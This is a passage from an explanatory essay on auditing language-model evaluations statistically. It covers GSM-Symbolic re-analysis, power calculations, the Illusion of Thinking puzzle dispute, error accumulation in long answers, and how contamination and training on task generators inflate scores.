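- gemma-2-9b and Mathstral had a drop only with the original prompt, and number size didn't explain it. Długosz and colleagues could think of no explanation except patterns learned in training.
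- Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original questions fell from 55 per cent to 21 and 16 per cent with the written prompts, and many of its replies were empty. It apparently couldn't follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time.

These guesses are plausible, but they rest on small differences. Eight models with four prompts make 32 tests, and one or two would be significant by chance. Four were significant, and only two of those remained so after correction. Długosz and colleagues had also chosen the eight models because their drops were significant, and results chosen this way tend to shrink when retested, whatever the prompt. Phi-2 is a further complication because it left many questions unanswered, but only with the original prompt.

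### What the re-evaluation leaves open

Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided result with independent models, but many of these models belong to the same families and all answered the same 100 originals. If those originals happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model's score would tend to fall. Ivanova and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap between models by testing one per family, and found weak evidence of a general drop, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.078 for two selections of seven models.

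For a single model, the experiment could detect only large drops. In the reproduction, every drop above 7.1 points was significant and every drop below 6.8 was not. Gemma-7b's score fell by only 0.3 points, but its interval included a near-halving of the odds of a correct answer. So a non-significant result here doesn't show that a model did equally well on the variants.

The weak point was having only 100 original questions. With ρ at 0.5 and accuracy at 80 per cent, 100 originals give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop only if it is at least about eight points, however many variants each one has. Detecting a five-point drop with the same probability would take about 250 originals, which GSM8K could easily have supplied.

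Długosz and colleagues also tested only old models with at most 27 billion parameters, and none of the closed models, so their results are weak evidence about current leading models. They could not be sure they had tested the same versions as Mirzadeh and colleagues, who had not recorded which versions they used, and the two studies' scores on the original questions differed by up to 22 points.

They did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which were the strongest evidence in the original paper. Ivanova and colleagues found the drop in accuracy with these clauses significant for every model, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) casts doubt on what it means. Apple had not released those questions, so the paper used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 variants, and reproduced a drop of almost the same size. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and passed only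 117. In one rejected clause, three of a player's basketball shots were later found to be worth two points rather than three, which a sensible reader might well take into account. On the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

Much of the original effect may therefore have come from ambiguous questions. But a test with only 117 questions could easily fail to detect a drop of two or three points, and a language model that screens clauses may tend to keep those that language models easily ignore. When a second model, Claude Opus, did the screening, it kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

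### Planning the comparison

To find out whether one model is better than another, or whether a new version is worse than the last, an auditor should give both models the same instances and analyse the difference on each instance instead of comparing two separate averages. Models tend to fail on the same questions, and taking differences removes the variation due to this shared difficulty. Two models can therefore differ reliably even when their individual confidence intervals overlap.

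Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. For the usual 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance level, Miller's formula for the number of independent questions comes to

> n = 7.85 × V/δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance of the differences on single questions. In Miller's example, V is 1/9 and δ is three points, so the test needs about 969 questions. When each answer is simply right or wrong, V is roughly the share of instances on which exactly one of the two models succeeds. If that is 20 per cent, detecting three points takes about 1,740 instances.

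When instances come from templates, the auditor multiplies n by a design effect, calculated from the ρ of the differences between the models' scores instead of the ρ of the scores themselves. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated this for nine pairs of similarly ranked models on MMLU-Pro, with its 14 subjects as the groups. The median ρ was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, that nearly doubled the number of questions required. For one pair, whose gap came mostly from particular subjects, the design effect was 31.5. Because ρ varies so widely, a pilot run with perhaps 30 templates and ten instances of each is a better guide than a ρ taken from another benchmark.

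An audit that compares many models needs a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Holm's. Four models make six pairs, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) puts the chance of at least one false positive without one at up to 26 per cent if the six tests were independent, and about 19 per cent in a simulation. The correction has to count every comparison the auditor made, including those left out of the published report. For confidence intervals that should all hold at once on fewer than 100 instances, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák method, which for six comparisons means using 99.15 per cent intervals instead of 95 per cent ones.

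Software can now do most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons, describes its methods as decades old. Government bodies also use mixed models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses them to estimate how difficult each question is and to separate the sources of variation in a score. The UK's AI Security Institute has built HiBayES, a Bayesian version for results nested in several levels, such as attempts within questions within subjects.

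None of these methods helps if the auditor chooses the analysis after seeing the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues in which language models labelled data for researchers. Someone acting in bad faith could have reversed the direction of 68 per cent of the significant effects by choosing which model and prompt to use. An honest auditor who tries several prompts and graders and keeps the most striking result can do the same by accident. Adding instances doesn't help, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt or grader.

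Before the main run, the auditor should therefore fix the templates, the number of instances, the comparisons and the correction for multiple comparisons, along with the prompt and the grading rule. An auditor who wants to show that a model has *not* changed should also fix a margin in advance, which sets how large a change can be and still count as negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with an equivalence test, which supports "no meaningful change" only if the whole interval lies within the margin. With a margin of three points, a drop of 0.3 points with an interval of ±2 would pass, but the same drop with an interval of ±6 would be inconclusive. The study also compares two samples from one unchanged model, so any reported difference between them must be a false alarm.

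## What does it show when a model fails a synthetic task?

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability but doesn't show it under the test conditions. A riddle about chameleons illustrates the difference. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, though proving this takes some thought. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge et al., 2025) changes the 13 to 15, which makes the riddle easy. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, so they can all become maroon.

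Malek and colleagues simplified 97 well-known puzzles in this way, and all ten models they tested did worse on the easy versions. OpenAI's o1 solved 87 per cent of the originals but only 60 per cent of the easy ones. On 22 of the easy versions, it answered wrongly by repeating the famous puzzle's solution almost exactly. The researchers then disguised 64 of the easy versions without changing the logic, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans. All nine models in this test did better on the disguised versions, with Gemini 2.0 Flash rising from 53 to 70 per cent. At least some of the failures therefore came from the familiar wording rather than an inability to do the reasoning.

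Before concluding that a model can't do something, an auditor should consider six other explanations:

- The instance is broken, so no answer could be right.
- The grader rejects correct answers, for instance because of their format.
- The reply reaches the output limit before the answer is complete.
- The instructions are unclear, and the model solves a different problem from the one the auditor had in mind.
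- The task makes an extra demand that has nothing to do with the ability. In Malek's tests, GPT-4o could count how often one word occurred in a long paragraph, but it usually failed to count a single letter. Models read tokens, not letters, so the second task also tests spelling.
- The model was unlucky, and would succeed on most other attempts.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known argument over a failure began in June 2025, when Apple researchers, including several from the GSM-Symbolic project, published a study of four puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

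- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one.
- In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a piece of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
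- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked extended reasoning. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to the same model without it, and DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3. The models had no tools and could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator played through the moves. An answer with any illegal move counted as wrong.

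On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or nearly zero. The reasoning models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but they began to use fewer near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most were far below the token limit. This drop in reasoning tokens was steepest for OpenAI's o3-mini.

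Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". They added that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that the puzzles represent a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

Bad luck can't explain the collapse, because a model that solved a puzzle one time in five would fail 25 attempts in a row less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But each puzzle size had only one starting position, so the 25 attempts all repeated the same instance. The other explanations took longer to resolve.

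### Crossings that nobody could make

The first version of the study included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed this out within days and raised several other objections. The comment spread widely. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he later told readers the piece was a joke full of errors. In a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" and describes the moment "I realised I'd messed up". Individual objections can still be correct, so each has to be checked separately.

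The objection that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible is correct. A boat for two can take at most three pairs across and a boat for three at most five, while a boat for four can take any number. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger puzzles from their revised version. They replied that the models they tested had mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 crossings. So the collapse they reported didn't depend on the impossible puzzles.

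When the puzzles were solvable, the results did depend on the model. A follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., July 2025), gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, and it reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

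The number of pairs, like the number of steps in the eight-box task, is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. With a boat for four, it always works to send two complete pairs over, bring one pair back, and repeat. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings, but a model that has found this routine only has to keep repeating it.

Lawsen also found that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. The shortest sequence is much harder to find than one that just works, so a model that followed the prompt could have spent effort on a requirement that the simulator didn't check. The prompt in the revised version asks only for a sequence of moves.

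### Long answers and small errors

The Tower of Hanoi raises a different problem, because each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. Its last two columns give the chance of a perfect answer if a model has a 99 or 99.9 per cent chance of getting each move right, independently of the others.

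| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect at 99% per move | Perfect at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 | 0.03% |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could write out the moves for 13 disks in this format, so Shojaee and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 disks. But the reasoning models had begun to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves uses only a small part of the limit. Lawsen concedes this in the corrected comment and suggests that the models chose to stop early, quoting one reply that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

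Stopping early may explain some replies, but it doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues recorded. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Stopping early would shorten a list of moves, but it wouldn't introduce the illegal moves found in these lists.

Lawsen's comment also discusses an older argument about long answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and one wrong token spoils the answer, it will write all T tokens correctly with probability pᵀ. For T = 10,000, this is about 37 per cent when p = 0.9999 and less than 0.005 per cent when p = 0.999. Lawsen criticises the formula because it assumes that a model can't notice the problem and adapt, but it still offers a simple explanation for the collapse. In the 99 per cent column of the table, the score drops from 73 per cent at five disks to 8 per cent at eight. On a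 graph this would look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the chance of getting each move right stays the same.

Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to test whether randomness in choosing tokens caused its failures. The model did slightly worse, failing at eight disks, where it had previously succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not an accumulation of errors, because at temperature zero a model still writes a wrong move whenever it assigns that move the highest probability.

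But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, and with a constant rate the first error would come at about the same point in both. River Crossing fits this explanation even less well. To score as low as 5 per cent on a puzzle with 11 crossings, a model would have to get each crossing right only about 76 per cent of the time, and errors that frequent are hardly occasional slips.

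*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) examines more closely how errors accumulate. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for only the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and gave them a rule for choosing the disk. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1 shows which disk to move. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, even though the models didn't have to find a strategy themselves.

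Raju and Netrapalli also found that the simple formula, which assumes independent errors, fitted their data badly. In their own model, small errors in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to pick out the relevant parts of its text, build up over the task until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. A formula with two adjustable numbers fitted the results well on nearly all of eight tasks, although it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They take the good fit for the Tower of Hanoi as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

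A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many gradual declines, so the fit alone is modest evidence for the mechanism. A further experiment is more persuasive. It had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit in a multiplication with its place in the number, which should make the right digit easier to pick out. Flash then outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given an ordinary prompt.

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

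Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as they did without it. They argue that following a method should take much less work than discovering one, and that the models therefore have trouble carrying out logical steps. This is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, since the algorithm determines every move. But their algorithm for Checkers Jumping is a search that tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to do the searching, so the lack of improvement is less surprising.

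Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation organisation METR, quoted in The Decoder, similarly asked why anyone should judge a model without the code tools that ordinary chat products provide. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning.

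Both sides have a point because they are measuring different abilities, knowing a method for the Tower of Hanoi and carrying it out in text for hundreds of moves. The models evidently knew the method but could not carry it out on larger puzzles. That may not matter to a company whose software lets the model run code, but it matters more if the model has to keep a long record without code. Neither result settles whether the model could find a method for a puzzle it had never seen.

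The two sides also disagree about why the models wrote less as the puzzles became very hard. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a sign of a limit on how far reasoning can scale. Chan thinks the models recognised that writing thousands of moves was a bad idea and looked for alternatives. Token counts can't distinguish these explanations. An auditor could learn more by telling the model that a complete list is required, however long, and counting how many replies still stop early.

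### What still failed after the repairs

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues divided the Tower of Hanoi into short requests, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time from the position it had just reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which suggests that long outputs were not the main problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

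Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the puzzle is difficult because of its structure, not the length of the answer. Their experiment is evidence against the output limit as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors. Eight disks require 255 correct moves, and a model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time has an 8 per cent chance of a perfect solution, however many requests the auditor divides the moves into.

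*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, October 2025) removed more of the possible causes of failure. A program kept track of the disks, showed the model the new position after every move and blocked illegal moves. The model could also undo a mistake, so a mistake no longer ended the attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 nevertheless collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops. With eight disks, when they returned to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40 per cent of the time.

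Su and colleagues also repeated the original test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy still collapsed, although no reply reached the limit, so truncation wasn't the main cause at those sizes. Their interactive test is weaker evidence about reasoning models, because both models tested were versions without extended reasoning and each result comes from a single run. Choosing a move from an unfamiliar position may also be harder than continuing a well-known sequence from the start.

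Another design has the model write both its next move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026) uses this format for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, with the best strategy in the prompt and no tools. The auditor can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move followed by a mistake in recording the position, two errors that look the same in a bare list of moves.

### Later models

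No one seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on all four puzzles. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, rebuilt the set and used a search program to find the shortest solution to every instance, which also confirmed that every instance can be solved. But they trained and tested only two very small models, with 60 and 124 million parameters. Those models' scores, including zero on River Crossing, don't show how a leading model would perform.

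The closest evidence comes from a different task, used in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), in which models reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, the model receives all the correct earlier terms and a new set of examples, so mistakes can't carry over from one step to the next. But it has to cancel the effect of the earlier terms on each example before it can identify the next term, and the amount of cancelling grows with the number of terms.

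Koplow and colleagues found that, without tools, both small and frontier models became much less accurate as the number of terms increased, and the small ones failed sooner. Accuracy didn't collapse in this way when the models could write and run code. So newer models can still fail at long calculations when they work in text without tools. This task doesn't measure how large a Tower of Hanoi they can solve.

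### Simple tasks made longer

Malek and colleagues, who had simplified the famous puzzles, also generated tasks that are tedious for people but not conceptually hard. The models had to count words, evaluate logical formulas, answer arithmetic questions about people exchanging things, and plan trips between cities. Most results come from 20 random instances per setting. On several tasks, the model had five attempts at each instance and needed only one success, so bad luck is a less likely explanation for failure.

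Scores generally fell as the tasks grew. When DeepSeek-R1 had to count six different words, it succeeded on 95 per cent of the shorter paragraphs and 35 per cent of the longer ones. o1 scored 95 per cent on those longer paragraphs, but its score fell below 40 per cent when Malek and colleagues lengthened the text to at least 2,000 words. In the largest formula task, where guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent, seven models scored between 17 and 43 per cent.

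With 20 instances, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points. A drop from 95 to 35 per cent is far too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences between models could be. The settings also change several things at once, since a longer paragraph means more counting and more text to search. Malek and colleagues suggest causes such as accumulated errors, overlooked details and guessing. They found examples of these in the replies but didn't measure how much each contributed.

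An auditor should check a model's scores on the easiest items, because low scores there can reveal faults in the test. When DeepSeek-R1 had to pick the correct negation of a formula from four options, it scored 15 per cent on the smallest formulas, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but between 68 and 82 per cent on the largest. A model that can negate a large formula can almost certainly negate a small one, so a problem with the format or the grading is a more likely explanation for the low score than inability.

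### When a failure is evidence of inability

The disputes over these puzzles suggest a series of checks, most of which an auditor can do through an ordinary endpoint.

1. Solve every instance with a program and run the solution through the grader. This would have caught the impossible crossings.
2. Check that the model solves small instances in the same format. If it does, it has understood the instructions and the grader can read its replies.
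3. Sort the failures into wrong answers, unreadable replies, replies that stopped early and replies that reached the limit. Only the wrong answers are direct evidence about the ability.
4. Remove one suspected obstacle at a time and retest on the same instances. The auditor can supply the method, keep track of the position for the model, disguise a familiar puzzle or allow code. If the score recovers, the failure belongs to whatever the auditor removed.
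5. Test single steps taken from the middle of long solutions. If the model gets 99 per cent of them right and its full solutions fail about as often as the table predicts, it can do each step but can't keep it up.
6. Try hard to make the model succeed, with different wordings, worked examples, a larger token budget and more attempts. An auditor who has the weights can also train the model briefly on small instances and see whether it then solves large ones.

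A model that still fails after all this probably lacks the ability under those conditions, though someone may later find a prompt that works. The conclusion should also name the specific failure the auditor observed, such as being unable to write out the moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error. Four puzzles test too little to show that a model can't reason.

A sentence that reports a failure should include the test conditions and the date. A careful account of the Apple study's result would be that in the first half of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, no tools and a limit of 64,000 tokens, succeeded in few if any of 25 attempts at a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. A later model, or the same model with a code interpreter, needs a new test. A month after the study appeared, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving the River Crossing puzzles that the study's models had failed to solve.

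## What does it show when a model passes?

Suppose a model answers 200 of 210 box questions correctly. Guessing among the seven possible boxes would give about 30 right answers, so luck isn't a serious explanation. If the answer key and the verifier are sound, the model can produce right answers to these questions, in this wording and at these settings. The delivery firm wants to know something wider, which is whether the model can follow references in the firm's own records. A model could get the same score without that ability:

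- Its training data may have contained the same instances with their answers.
- The data may have contained close variants of them.
- The developer may have trained it on problems from the same generator.
- A shortcut, such as counting lines, may lead to the right answer.

### Memorised answers

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately contaminated models to see how far memory alone can raise a score. They trained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set and its worked solutions. The models had to write out their answers, so they could not rely on remembering a multiple-choice letter. Scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models with ten copies or fewer, but jumped almost to the maximum at around 100 copies.

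The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Accuracy fell to 0.04 per cent or less, however many copies of the original problems were in a model's training data. Sampling at a higher temperature also revealed memorisation, because one unusual token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised answer. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but it cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

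These models could solve practically no MATH problems without contamination, so the experiment can't show how memory and real skill combine in a stronger model. The amount of contamination was also large. A hundred copies come to about 140 million tokens, or 2 per cent of the largest model's training data. Training on additional fresh text weakened the effect.

An auditor can rule out memorised answers on generated tasks by changing the seed to produce new instances. If a model does much worse on these than on published ones, memorisation is a likely reason.

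### Close variants

Putting new numbers in a test problem helps less if the model has learned from problems that differ from it only on the surface. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call these semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. A duplicate may share no phrase with the test problem, but a model that learns to solve one can solve the other.

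They searched for such duplicates in Olmo 3's published training data. A program converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and found the training texts closest to each test item. The search covered all the post-training data and 1 per cent of the pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. Two texts can be close only because they share a topic, so a language model then judged whether the candidates were duplicates, checking up to 100 per item from each of five datasets, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs it accepted.

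Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the competition problems in CodeForces. Developers usually filter test items out of training data by looking for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several filters, none of which removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates on its own.

The researchers describe these figures as lower bounds, since they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But one match is enough to count a problem as duplicated, so with hundreds of candidates per problem, even rare false matches can inflate the total. On pairs the researchers had labelled themselves, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates. This casts little doubt on the MBPP result, because about 40 per cent of the close matches there were duplicates. For CodeForces,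 a safer figure may be the 28 per cent of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent on both halves, including the one with no duplicates in the training set. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a separate set of mystery puzzles, stayed about the same. They call this shallow generalization, because the model improves on the whole benchmark but not on related ones.

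The other benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Duplicates of MBPP exercises raised accuracy by seven points on the unseen half and by nearly 12 on HumanEval, a different coding test, so the model had apparently learned something more general. The flat TrueDetective score is also weak evidence, because Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent where guessing would get about 24, and a modest improvement could go undetected on a test this hard.

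In a more realistic trial, the training set contained four duplicates of each item per 10,000 examples, the rate estimated from MBPP. Three models trained on this set each scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than the same model trained on clean data. The overall share of duplicates was still high, because those of all 125 items together made up 5 per cent of the training set.

Problems generated from one template are almost by definition semantic duplicates, so a training set with a few hundred marble problems contains close variants of every marble problem an auditor could generate.

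### Training on the generator

A developer can go further by training on the generator itself, rewarding the model for answers that the verifier accepts. Stojanovski and colleagues, who built Reasoning Gym for such training, argue that its endless new instances eliminate concerns about memorisation. They do prevent the model from memorising answers, but it can still learn the task family.

In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) trained models on five Reasoning Gym generators. Their method keeps adjusting the generator's settings so that the model mostly gets problems it can solve only some of the time. One generator, Dice, asks for the exact probability of a result from rolling several dice with various numbers of sides. After 500 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.8 per cent on Dice, compared with 33.3 per cent for the best rival training method.

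Faro and colleagues kept the test settings out of training and used 200 new problems for each setting. So an auditor who downloaded Reasoning Gym, picked a new seed and chose an unusual set of dice could have seen the same high score, with no sign that the model had been trained on this kind of problem.

A model that passes after practising on the task generator can still work out many dice probabilities, and someone who needs them has little reason to care how it learned. But its score is much weaker evidence that it can handle probability in general. Suppose that 90 per cent of models with the general ability pass, but only 5 per cent of those without it. An auditor who starts with even odds can be 95 per cent confident after a pass. If practice on the generator raises the 5 per cent to 80 per cent, the same score justifies only 53 per cent confidence. These percentages are invented, but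 they illustrate why the auditor needs to know about the training.

### How far does the skill extend?

Researchers have tested whether skill transfers between tasks by training models on some tasks and testing them on others, with mixed results. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on algorithmic tasks, its algebra score rose from 24 to 53 per cent. But training on algebra or games lowered its score on ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, by about two points. Training on generated mathematics problems raised Qwen's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points but a Llama model's by only 1.1. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, which is less than the standard error.

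The choice of generators matters too. Sileo and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training text of a 3-billion-parameter model with generated problems. The model's score on DROP, the reading test, rose from 33.1 to 41.7 when the problems came from their own collection, but didn't rise when they came from SynLogic.

*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) trained a model on variants of 20 tasks from Claw-Eval, a benchmark for AI agents, and then tested it on the whole benchmark, which allows a direct comparison between familiar and unfamiliar task families. On the 179 tasks from other families, the model's success rate rose from 54.3 to 62.9 per cent. The published totals imply that it rose from about 26 to 86 per cent on the original 20 tasks. Those 20 were hard tasks with more room for improvement, but an auditor who tested only them would have seen a gain of about 60 percentage points, when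 the gain on the other tasks was less than nine.

For the box task, an auditor can check how far a pass extends by moving away from the original test in steps. After drawing a new seed, the auditor could use 40 boxes and up to 15 steps. The next change could be the wording, with couriers who hand parcels to one another instead of boxes with notes. A new family could list employees and their managers among other facts, and ask who is four levels above a given person. The likely results depend on how the model passed:

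| Source of the original pass | New seed | Wider range | New wording | New family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut in the layout | Passes | Passes | Passes if the layout is the same | Usually fails |
| Practice on the generator | Passes | May decline | May decline | Often declines |
| General ability | Passes | Declines slowly | Passes | Passes |

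These are tendencies, and a low score in a later column needs to be interpreted as carefully as any other failure. Even a capable model makes more mistakes on longer chains, and a new family may be harder for reasons unrelated to following references. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on basic data-structure operations were then given a harder structure that also required them to split a set of points. The earlier training helped little, while training directly on the harder task helped a lot. Failure on the harder task doesn't show that the basic skills were shallow, because the models had never learned to split the points. The auditor can reduce this problem by checking that other models, which are unlikely to have been trained on the original generator, score about the same on the old and new families.

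*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) used a graded test of this kind after training an agent on generated environments. Average scores rose by 0.56 on held-out tasks from the training families and by 0.63 on new but similar families. Scores rose by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of more distant families, which changed the structure of the decisions or limited how the agent could explore. An auditor who tested only similar families would have missed these smaller gains.

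Shortcuts may also explain why some training transfers poorly. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on generated geometry pictures transferred less well to other visual tasks than training on more varied puzzles did. The paper suggests, as a plausible explanation, that many of the geometry problems require little more than reading a quantity off the picture.

A new family is useful only while developers haven't trained on it. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a public generator for training AI research agents, along with a small fixed test set. They ask people not to intentionally optimise for the test set, but acknowledge that contamination remains possible. Keeping seeds private doesn't prevent a developer from training on a public generator, so an auditor who publishes one could keep a related family private.

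### Tasks that no model has seen

Another way to rule out practice is to invent tasks unlike anything in the training data. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used invented languages to test the claim that language models only recombine superficial patterns. They described each language in ordinary English, without sample outputs, and collected 50 replies per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base model Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode.

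One experiment used two prompts that listed the same pairs of letters, all rare in English. The first asked for an ordinary story, while the second presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. A model that merely echoed its prompt should have used the rare pairs about equally often in both cases. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was 0.2 per cent with the first prompt and 57 per cent with the second. For Llama, the difference between the two prompts was not statistically significant.

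In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" to each main verb. When also told that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model produced less similar verb pairs.

The hardest tasks required translating between two invented systems, using 15 or more rules at once. In one task, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the ending changes the meaning. Another used mostly numbers and punctuation, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. In that second task, the median similarity score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo and Llama, where 1 is a perfect match.

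Qwen3 with thinking occasionally produced exactly the expected translation. This is the study's best evidence, because it is hard to see how a model could do that without applying the rules. Some of the other comparisons were easy to pass. In the easier translation task, all the models came closer to the answer than random strings did, but copying words from the prompt could account for some of that.

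Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight public training collections for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. Only one phrase appeared, a few times and in unrelated contexts, so the models are unlikely to have seen these particular rules. The search is weaker evidence that they hadn't practised similar tasks, because text searches missed most of the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data, and codes and invented languages are common on the internet.

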